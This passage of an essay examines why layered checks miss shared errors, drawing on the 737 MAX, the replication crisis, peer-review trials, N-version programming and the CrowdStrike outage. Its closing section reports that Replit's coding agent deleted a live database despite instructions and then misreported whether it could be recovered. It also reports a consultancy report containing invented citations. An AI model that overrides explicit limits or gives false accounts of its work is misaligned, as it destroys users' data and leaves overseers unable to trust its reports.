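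A smaller fault shows how an honest error can turn into concealment. Every MAX should have had an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing tested the software in 2015 without noticing the mistake. It discovered the problem in August 2017, decided to wait until 2020 to correct it, and prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. It did not publicly acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash.

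Forkner's case is harder to judge. In November 2016, he noticed in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed and told a colleague that he had unknowingly misled regulators, according to messages released in 2019. Two months later, he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document. His lawyer said the messages were about a faulty simulator, and a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

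The case against Boeing itself never reached trial. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts that the Justice Department charged the company in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for those acts in an agreement that deferred prosecution. It pleaded not guilty at a hearing in 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*. In 2024 the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud, but in 2025 it agreed to drop the case.

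Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety measures (Fortune, 2025). It could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but he dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he could not overrule the government merely for disagreeing with it. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and then declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

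In August 2026, Boeing accepted full responsibility in open court for the Ethiopian Airlines crash (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). Accepting responsibility does not mean admitting an intent to deceive, so this does not settle whether the errors were honest.

The evidence best fits a mixture of honest error and deliberate concealment. Relying on one sensor, assuming a four-second response and dismissing repeated activation were probably honest engineering errors. The 2013 plan was a deliberate attempt to avoid extra scrutiny, although the employees who made it may well have thought MCAS was harmless, since at the time it could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing kept describing the system in much the same way after making it four times as powerful. The concealment kept important information from people who might have found the faults in MCAS,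 although it did not create those faults.

### The redesigned MCAS and the new rules

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The new MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. These changes largely restored the protections Boeing had built into the tanker. Pilots must also train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had worked for years to avoid.

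The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced at least one FAA simulator test for the aircraft's return to service. The test measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and the assumption about their reaction time was the one that most needed an independent check. The committee could not establish more because the FAA was slow to provide documents and witnesses.

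The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes a reform plan the agency published that May. In December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened the FAA's control over delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information. The FAA has also used technical advisory boards to re-examine certification projects. According to a guide from Union College, these boards look for new features whose failure could be catastrophic and check whether the right FAA offices have been involved. The FAA set one up for the MAX's return to service and another for Boeing's 777X.

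A board of this kind might have caught the MCAS problem, because people in different parts of the FAA knew different things about the system. But its members would have needed to know about the redesign, and they would still have depended on Boeing for much of their information.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and lists two as still open. One of the two is for the FAA to update its Changed Product Rule to deal better with new technology. The rule governs how manufacturers certify new versions of existing aircraft, and Boeing had certified the MAX as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967.

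## The replication crisis and the selection of false results

The replication crisis extends from psychology and economics to cancer biology, and roughly half of the findings that large projects have retested did not hold up. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes could point to particular mistakes, such as relying on one sensor, but many false findings do not result from any such mistake. A researcher can run a study competently, analyse it in good faith and still get a false result by chance. Chance results are often striking, so researchers and journals tend to select them.

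False findings can be expensive. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) describes how an institute retested more than 100 potential drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Earlier research had reported that the drugs slowed the disease in mice, but the institute found no benefit from any of them. Eight of the drugs failed in clinical trials that cost millions and involved thousands of participants.

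### How good-faith research produces false findings

Scientists usually claim a finding when a result is statistically significant, meaning its p-value is below a threshold called α, usually 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. So even flawless studies of effects that don't exist will produce a "finding" about 5% of the time.

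Small samples make this worse. A study's power is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. Small studies have low power, and when they do detect an effect, they tend to exaggerate it. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points, and a small trial measures this with a standard error of 2, meaning that its estimates typically miss the true value by about 2 points. The result is statistically significant only if the estimate is at least 3.9 points. About one trial in six will reach that threshold by luck, and each of those will report at least 1.95 times the true effect. If journals publish only these trials, every published estimate will be badly exaggerated, even though every team worked honestly.

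After seeing their data, researchers can also exclude certain patients, change the definition of a disease or analyze an unplanned subgroup. Each choice may be defensible. But if someone tries five independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance is lower, but still above 5%. This can happen even if nobody sets out to try all five. Rechecking only the disappointing results, as Reinhart and Rogoff may have done, has a similar effect.

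Finally, positive results are easier to publish. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,066 claims in 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% were statistically significant. If scientists published every result, they could reach that figure only if almost all the hypotheses they tested were true and their studies hardly ever missed an effect. It is much more likely that many negative results were never published.

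### Ioannidis's formula

How many published findings should we expect to be false? Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, answered with a formula that needs only three numbers: α, the power 1−β, and the prior odds R. R is the number of true relationships divided by the number of false ones among all those that a field tests. The share of positive findings that are true, which he calls the positive predictive value or PPV, is

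PPV = (1−β)R / (R − βR + α)

The top of the fraction stands for true relationships that studies detect. The bottom adds the false ones that pass the threshold by chance.

If R = 0.1, power is 0.5 and α = 0.05, then out of 1,100 hypotheses, 100 are true and 1,000 are false. Studies detect half of the true ones, which gives 50 correct findings, and 5% of the false ones also test positive, which gives 50 false findings. The formula gives the same proportion of correct findings, 0.05 / (0.1 − 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5. Half of the positive findings are false, although α is only 5% and nobody has done anything wrong.

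Ioannidis then adds bias, written u. This is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, because of flaws in the design, flexible analysis or selective reporting. The formula becomes

PPV = ([1−β]R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

With the same 1,100 hypotheses, bias has these effects:

| Bias u | True positive findings | False positive findings | Share true |
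|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 145 | 27.5% |
| 0.3 | 65 | 335 | 16% |

Bias leads to the reporting of a few true effects that the studies had missed, but it adds far more false findings, because the field tests ten false hypotheses for every true one. Larger studies help little while the bias remains. With u = 0.3, raising the power from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the share of findings that are true only from 16% to 20%.

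"Why Most Published Research Findings Are False," by John Ioannidis, contains a small error. In one example, ten of 100,000 gene variants affect the risk of schizophrenia. If ten teams search independently and one reports a link, Ioannidis says the chance that it is real is 1.5 in 10,000, but his formula gives 2.5 in 10,000. Both numbers are tiny, so the conclusion still holds. Any reader can find the error because the paper includes the formula and its inputs.

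Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but considered the proof partly circular. They argued that the model assumes studies provide so little evidence that hardly any could be convincing. The bias term, u, shows why they might think so. Even in a study with no chance errors, the share of findings that are true cannot exceed R / (R + u), which is 25% when R = 0.1 and u = 0.3, however many patients take part.

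Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, denied having claimed that no study can be convincing. In his examples, the probability that a finding is true ranged from 0.1% for searches through thousands of genes to 85% for a good randomised trial of a treatment that already had an even chance of working. He also argued that, even without bias, most findings from research other than large studies and randomised trials would probably be false.

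Both sides accept the arithmetic but dispute the inputs. Nobody can observe R or u directly, and the title's claim that *most* findings are false depends on their values. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that other critics, too, have found the model's assumptions too pessimistic. The model is also crude because it treats every hypothesis as either true or false, while many real effects are just smaller than reported.

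A positive finding is much more likely to be true if a second study confirms it. In the example without bias, a positive finding has a 50% chance of being true, and a positive result from an independent study with the same power raises that to 91%. But if both studies have a bias of 0.3, two positive results raise the chance only to 27%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make the general argument for replication in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They also cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times had held up consistently.

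### Repeating the studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports how a team of 270 researchers repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. The team used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to comment on their plans, and registered those plans publicly before they began. On average, the replications had a 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

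Ninety-seven of the 100 original studies reported positive results. If all of those effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have been significant in the same direction, but only 35 were. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

The details fit Ioannidis's model fairly well. Results replicated more often when the original statistical evidence was stronger and less often when they were surprising, presumably because surprising results had lower prior odds. About half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology. Cognitive psychologists more often test the same people under several conditions, which gives them more statistical power from the same number of participants.

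Cancer biology was harder to test. Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. The data needed to calculate the original effect sizes and plan a suitable sample were public for just four of the 193 experiments (Errington, Denis and colleagues, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, 2021). Of the positive effects the team could test statistically, 43% were significant in the same direction, against an expected 87%. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen had earlier reported even lower success rates, of 25% and 11%, but published too little about the studies for anyone to work out why the replications had failed.

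The broadest test so far is SCORE, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Tyner and colleagues report an overall success rate of 49% for its replications of papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The rate in economics, including finance, was 42.5%, the lowest of the six disciplines, but that figure comes from only 24 papers, and the differences between disciplines could easily be due to chance. Tim Parker, a biologist who did not take part, told The New York Times (2026) that the overall rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

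| | Psychology, 2015 | Cancer biology, 2021 | Social and behavioural sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the teams repeated | 100 studies | 50 experiments from 23 papers | 274 claims from 164 papers |
| Significant in the same direction | 36% of positive findings | 43% of positive effects | 49% of papers |
| Typical effect compared with the original | About half | 85% smaller | 0.10 instead of 0.25 |

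None of these samples is fully random. Teams chose studies they had the skills, equipment and money to repeat, and nobody knows whether more expensive studies would have replicated more or less often.

### What a failed replication means

A replication can go wrong too. The new team may lack the original researchers' skill, test a different kind of participant or miss a real effect by chance. Deciding what to copy can also be difficult. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone who repeats it years later could use Obama again or the current president, but either choice would differ from the original study in some way. Nosek and Errington point out in *Making sense of replications* (2017) that it is also unclear what counts as the "same" result.

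In the psychology project, a replication team's experience and expertise had almost no relationship with its success. The strength of the original evidence predicted the outcome better. This suggests that clumsy replication wasn't the main problem, because if it had been, experienced teams should have succeeded more often.

The objection about effect size is more serious. A study with a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the reported size has only about a 39% chance if the true effect is half as large. So if all the psychology findings had been real but reported at twice their true size, about 39% of the replications would have succeeded, which is close to the 36% that did. The replication rate therefore cannot show how many of the original findings were false.

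The failed replications provide better evidence. If all the effects had been real but smaller, many of the failures should have come close to significance. Instead, their p-values were spread widely, almost as they would be if none of the effects existed. A slight excess of low values suggested that at least one replication had missed a real effect. The cancer biology failures showed a similar pattern. The most likely explanation is that many original findings were false or close to it, and many of the others were real but exaggerated.

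The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling each replication's result with the original, which carries over any bias in the original. Under some of the stricter definitions, a replication fails even when its effect is significantly larger than the original effect.

A successful replication does not prove a claim, because both studies may overlook the same alternative explanation. A field in which everything replicated would probably be too cautious, since risky ideas produce many false leads along with an occasional discovery. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that picks out treatments worth testing in patients. They agree that it selects many findings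 that do not replicate, but nobody has measured how well it detects real effects. If scientists made it stricter, it might discard some of them.

### Planting errors for peer reviewers

Almost all of these findings had passed peer review. Several journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate errors and counting how many they noticed.

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number they found.

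In another trial that year, William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper claiming that the drug propranolol relieved migraine, planted ten major errors in it, and sent it to all the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 reviewers who replied missed two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions (reported in Sullivan 2024, *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?*).

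The largest of these trials, at the *BMJ*, involved 607 reviewers and three papers with nine major errors each. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that reviewers found an average of 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 errors in the three papers. They were best at spotting biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that favours one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error.

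These counts may underestimate what reviewers can do. Some reviewers probably stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper, and most knew they were in a study. But in Baxt's trial, the 15 reviewers who recommended acceptance had no such reason to stop, and they found only 17% of the major errors, while those who recommended rejection found 39%. Godlee's trial included a group who did not know about the experiment, and there was no significant difference between the groups.

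Training peer reviewers helped them find slightly more errors for a while. In Schroter, Black and colleagues' *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), some *BMJ* reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others received a package to study at home. On the next paper, which had nine major errors, the workshop group found 2.96 on average and the home-study group found 3.14, while untrained reviewers found 2.13. About six months after the training, the groups no longer differed significantly after adjusting for their earlier scores. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten trials and concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews, although most of the trials were small and the evidence is weak.

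Reviewers also look less closely at results they like. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues sent more than 200 reviewers one of two versions of an invented clinical trial, one with a positive result and the other with no difference between treatments. Each version contained five subtle errors, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version but only 0.41 in the positive one. They also gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, although the methods sections were identical, and were more likely to recommend it for publication.

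This finding is the most worrying of the set because a reviewer who checks positive results less carefully adds to the selection that has already taken place in the laboratory. Missing errors at random would not favor any particular conclusion. AI tools may help find the errors that reviewers miss, but they would also need to be tested for the same bias toward positive results.

### Honest error, questionable practices and fraud

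Some false findings involve no mistake. With α at 0.05, a careful researcher who tests 20 effects that don't exist should expect one positive result. Reporting all 20 tests would be honest, and readers could judge the positive result in light of the other 19.

Questionable research practices begin when researchers make such a result look stronger than it is. They may leave out failed tests, keep collecting data until the p-value drops below 0.05, or describe a pattern they found by chance as one they had predicted. Many of them believe they are only separating real effects from noise, and the American definition of research misconduct does not clearly cover all of these practices. But a researcher who hides tests because they contradict the published one is not making an honest error.

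Fraud also contributes to the problem. Sullivan puts the number of papers retracted in 2023 at 10,000, many of them from "paper mills", businesses that produce fake research for sale. Replication rates cannot show how much of the published literature is fraudulent, because fabricated results and honest results that arose by chance both fail to replicate.

Mistakes in a paper are weak evidence of fraud by themselves. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* cites a close examination of 100 clinical trials, 50 retracted and 50 not. The examiners found mathematical or factual discrepancies in 42 of the retracted trials and 24 of the others, so the retracted trials were less than twice as likely to contain one. Finding a discrepancy is therefore a good reason to ask for a trial's data, but not a good reason to accuse anyone of fraud.

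### Preregistration, registered reports and data sharing

Scientists have adopted three main remedies. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Data sharing lets other people rerun the analysis. In Ioannidis's formula, preregistration should reduce the part of u that comes from flexible analysis, and registered reports should also reduce the part that comes from journals' preference for positive results. Reviewers who see the plan in advance can also ask for a larger sample while there is still time to recruit one.

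The replication projects give some idea of what happens when researchers fix their analysis plans in advance and report every result. The Open Science Collaboration did both for its completed replications, so neither flexible analysis nor selective publication could inflate the results. The share of positive results fell from 97% in the original studies to 36% in the replications. Preregistration does not explain the whole drop, because the replicators also used larger samples on average and had less personal interest in a positive result.

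Most of the evidence on data sharing shows what goes wrong without it. The cancer biologists had to ask the original authors for details that the papers should have contained. These omissions were one reason the biologists completed only about a quarter of their planned experiments. The psychology project, by contrast, shared its data internally, and a second analyst independently reproduced the results of every replication.

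None of the three remedies protects against a faulty measurement that everyone in a field uses. A public plan does little good unless somebody compares it with the finished paper. It is too early to say how much the remedies have improved science as a whole. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication rates between papers published in 2009 and those published in 2018, but 164 papers are too few to reveal a modest improvement, and most of them were probably published before their fields had seriously adopted these practices.

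## Why several checks can miss the same error

The five failures happened in very different kinds of work, but some of the reasons why the checks failed recur from case to case.

| Case | Error | Check that should have caught it | Why it didn't | Earlier warnings | Who found the error, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Software could fire the full X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position | AECL's safety analysis of 1983 | It left out software errors | Burned patients, and reports of a "cursor up" problem | A hospital physicist and an operator found the first fault ten months after the first known overdose. AECL found the second the next year |
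| Mars Climate Orbiter | A file gave thruster data in the wrong units | An end-to-end test | Nobody seems to have completed one | Tracking that disagreed with the file from April 1999 | Navigators and spacecraft engineers, six days after the loss |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | A formula left out five countries, and some postwar data were missing | Peer review or recalculation | The paper skipped normal peer review, and readers did not have the spreadsheet | Printed averages that did not match the figures above them | A graduate student, three years after publication |
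| MCAS | One faulty sensor could push the nose down repeatedly | Boeing's hazard assessment and the FAA's review | Boeing assumed a four-second reaction, and key FAA engineers did not know about the redesign | A ten-second reaction in a simulator, and engineers' questions | Boeing engineers saw parts of the problem by 2015, but Boeing redesigned MCAS only after the first crash, in 2018 |
| Replication crisis | Journals published chance results as findings | Peer review | Reviewers missed most errors and could not see unpublished results | Ioannidis's argument of 2005 | Teams that repeated the studies, seven years later for the psychology papers of 2008 |

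The people officially responsible for checking the work seldom found the error; more often, someone found it while using the work or trying to repeat it. Leveson and Turner stress that users discovered the Therac-25's problems and then had to force AECL to respond. Users see how a product behaves in practice, while a reviewer may see only documents. But users usually start looking after the error has done harm.

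### Four recurring reasons

In each of the three engineering cases, somebody decided that the faulty part was not critical. AECL left the software out of its safety analysis, the Mars project did not list its thruster program as mission-critical, and Boeing did not give a false activation of MCAS the most severe rating. Safeguards such as the extra review for mission-critical software and the ban on relying on a single sensor depended on these decisions, so one wrong classification can remove several checks at once. This does not explain the two research cases. Reinhart and Rogoff's figure for high debt was their best-known result, so nobody considered it unimportant.

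In all three engineering cases, people also extended their trust in earlier work to new work. AECL reused old code, and the Mars navigators assumed that their spacecraft resembled the Global Surveyor. The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative model of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Such trust is reasonable only while the conditions of use stay the same. Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation was new and had no earlier record, so readers relied on the authors' reputation, as they relied on the journals' reputation in the replication crisis.

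A check may also share the assumptions of the work it tests. Boeing's original and revised hazard assessments both assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds, so the revision did not expose the problem. In the replication crisis, reviewers shared authors' preference for positive results. A check against the rules can also miss a problem that the rules do not cover. Boeing and the FAA both concluded that the MAX complied with regulations, and Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, called it "compliant and not safe", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

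Radio tracking of the Mars orbiter was an independent check and it worked, but nobody followed up the result properly. Nobody seems to have recalculated the result in Reinhart and Rogoff's paper before publication. Neither case involved checks with a shared blind spot, and checks that people skip or ignore may be at least as common. NASA's second report on the orbiter, which also drew on seven other failure investigations, traced most mission failures to breakdowns in existing communication channels or failure to follow existing processes.

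Finally, people explained anomalies away. Hospital staff and AECL considered a heating pad, a faulty switch and an electrical problem before anyone found the Therac-25's software faults. Boeing's engineers decided that other systems would react to a bad sensor. A scientist whose finding fails to replicate can blame the new team's lack of skill. The Mars case fits less well because the navigators left their anomaly unexplained, and Reinhart and Rogoff's paper hardly fits at all, since apparently nobody noticed the mismatched averages for three years.

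These reasons can reinforce one another. At Yakima, staff ruled out an overdose partly because they trusted AECL's earlier repair. When people believe that earlier checks have removed almost every error, an innocent explanation for an anomaly seems much more likely.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the probability that an error gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

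Now suppose that 10% of errors are of a kind that none of the three can see, such as a wrong assumption in the specification. If each check still catches 80% of all errors, it must find all of them among the visible 90%. It therefore catches 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89%, of the visible errors and misses one in nine. The share of errors that gets past all three checks is:

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ = 0.1012, or about 10.1%

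That is nearly 13 times as many as before, although each check performs exactly as well by itself. The gap grows with every check added:

| Number of checks | Errors missed if the checks are independent | Errors missed if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

A fourth check of the same kind hardly helps. A check of a different kind would reduce the share of errors missed from 10.1% to about 5.1%, even if it were much worse than the others and caught only half of all errors, including half of those the others always miss. A team that already has three similar checks should therefore prefer a mediocre check of a different kind to another good one of the same kind.

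If only 1% of errors were invisible to all three checks, the checks together would miss 1.7% of errors, more than twice the 0.8% expected if the checks failed independently.

Measuring each check's success rate separately cannot show whether the checks miss the same errors. That requires a set of known errors, so that the ones each check misses can be compared. One way to get such a set is to plant errors, as medical journals did to test their reviewers, but this covers only the kinds of error that the people planting them thought of.

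### Twenty-seven versions of one program

By the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The versions would run side by side and vote on each answer, so that the others would outvote a mistake in one. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed by too much.

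The expected gain from multi-version programming depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Leveson later co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25 accidents.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar data, test 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a single set might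 have removed the same faults from all of them.

They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 results it produced for each input with those of a trusted 28th version. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often at least two versions should fail on the same input by chance:

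P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If program versions fail independently, their individual failure rates can be used to calculate how often more than one should fail on the same test. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of such tests at 127 in a million. The actual number was 1,255, including two in which eight versions failed together. This was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, while 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

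Some students made the same mistake. For example, the program had to test whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor understanding of geometry, not to a flaw in the specification. About half of the faults they found appeared in two or more programs, and the program written by someone who had worked at JPL shared several faults with others.

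But *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that many of the joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different programs failed on them for different reasons. Two checkers can therefore miss the same problem without sharing a misconception.

Voting still helped a great deal. When three versions voted, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million tests to about 40, a factor of nearly 20. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one per million, a factor of more than 600.

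### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual classroom process with too few acceptance tests, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their later experiment, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

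Knight and Leveson replied that this experiment had counted identical faults but had not measured how often the versions failed together. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room for different designs. Knight and Leveson doubted that more testing would help much, because the people who write the tests are likely to overlook the same things as the programmers. In a study by Leveson and Timothy Shimeall, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused versions to fail together.

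The best evidence in the dispute is a NASA-led experiment reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program, using a process close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics was on the research team. According to Knight and Leveson, that team also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. A better process could still reduce joint failures, as the critics argue, but that would not make the remaining failures independent.

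Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming might still achieve the required reliability if engineers allowed for joint failures. Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and found 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

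Engineers cannot simply measure how often safeguards fail together in the most dangerous systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when they must be extremely rare. The aviation benchmark is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Any claim that several safeguards together meet that benchmark therefore has to rest on an argument for why they would not fail together.

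### One faulty update on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

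The error had been in the software since February. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches for signs of an attack, and the company regularly sends it new detection rules. In that month CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule whose definition listed 21 inputs, while the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how several checks missed this:

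1. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never needed the missing input.
2. The rule type passed a stress test, which also used a rule that matched any value.
3. The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard in that field, so they worked normally.
4. The July update contained a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's Content Validator, which checks rules before release, approved it because the validator also expected 21 inputs.

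When Falcon tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its data and crashed. Windows crashed too, because part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system. A simple check that the input existed before reading it would have kept the faulty rule from crashing the computer.

Each success made the next step seem safer. Intelligent Tech Channels reports that CrowdStrike released the update because of earlier tests, trust in the validator and previous successful releases. Those successes provided almost no evidence about the 21st field, because none of them had used it.

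The CrowdStrike failure was so widespread because customers received the same faulty file at almost the same moment, whereas the Therac-25's faults could harm patients at only 11 sites, one at a time. Millions of machines do not provide millions of independent tests if they all run identical code at once. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, in which an update goes to a small group of machines first and reaches more only if nothing goes wrong. This would probably have limited the damage to the first group, even though nobody knew about the mismatch.

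Staged releases work best for errors that are quickly noticed. Crashed computers are obvious, and about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online within ten days. A wrong unit or a miscalculated average produces a plausible number, so it could pass through every stage unnoticed.

### What failures cannot show

These cases are all famous because something went wrong, so we can't calculate an error rate from them, and they make warning signs look more reliable than they are. Suppose five of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and managers ignored a warning in all five. If managers also ignored warnings in 500 of the successful projects, only 5 of the 505 projects with an ignored warning ended in disaster, or about 1%. Someone who studied only the disasters would find an ignored warning every time.

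The same problem affects the four recurring reasons. Engineers reuse old designs, classify parts as non-critical and dismiss odd readings every day, usually without harm. To find out how much each habit increases the risk, researchers would need to study similar projects that succeeded. Knight and Leveson's experiment is more informative here because they counted every test, including those that all the programs passed.

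Commercial aviation is the best contrast to the list of disasters. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77. In 2018–22, which included both 737 MAX crashes, the rate was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. Airlines depend on many layers of protection, including certification, duplicate equipment, maintenance inspections, trained crews and air traffic control. If these layers had shared a major blind spot that nobody could correct, such a large improvement would have been very unlikely.

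The record does not show how much each layer contributed, because engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved. It also does not show that checks work equally well before an aircraft enters service. Much of aviation's success comes from investigating accidents and near misses, which can reveal errors that every earlier check missed. The industry could learn this way because even after a terrible crash, other people could still find and correct the cause.

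## How errors in AI-generated work get past review

All four recurring causes of the older failures have already let errors through in AI-generated work. So far the results have mostly been embarrassing or expensive. AI also adds two problems that were much less prominent in the older cases. It can produce work faster than people can review it, and its training can favour the errors that reviewers overlook.

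### Old reasons in new work

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands by itself. He had told it repeatedly to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts at the time, it deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Nobody had considered the live database critical enough to protect with more than a written instruction. Within days, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate live databases from development ones, a protection that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

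Trust in earlier work helped a faulty report get published the same month. Australia's employment department had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises unemployed people for missed obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a colleague's book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and neither did several other works in the references. That October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to refund part of its fee and had issued a corrected version disclosing the use of an OpenAI model. A detailed reference used to be fairly good evidence that the author had seen the work, because few people would bother to invent one. A language model can invent one with no extra effort, so readers who still rely on such detail will be misled.

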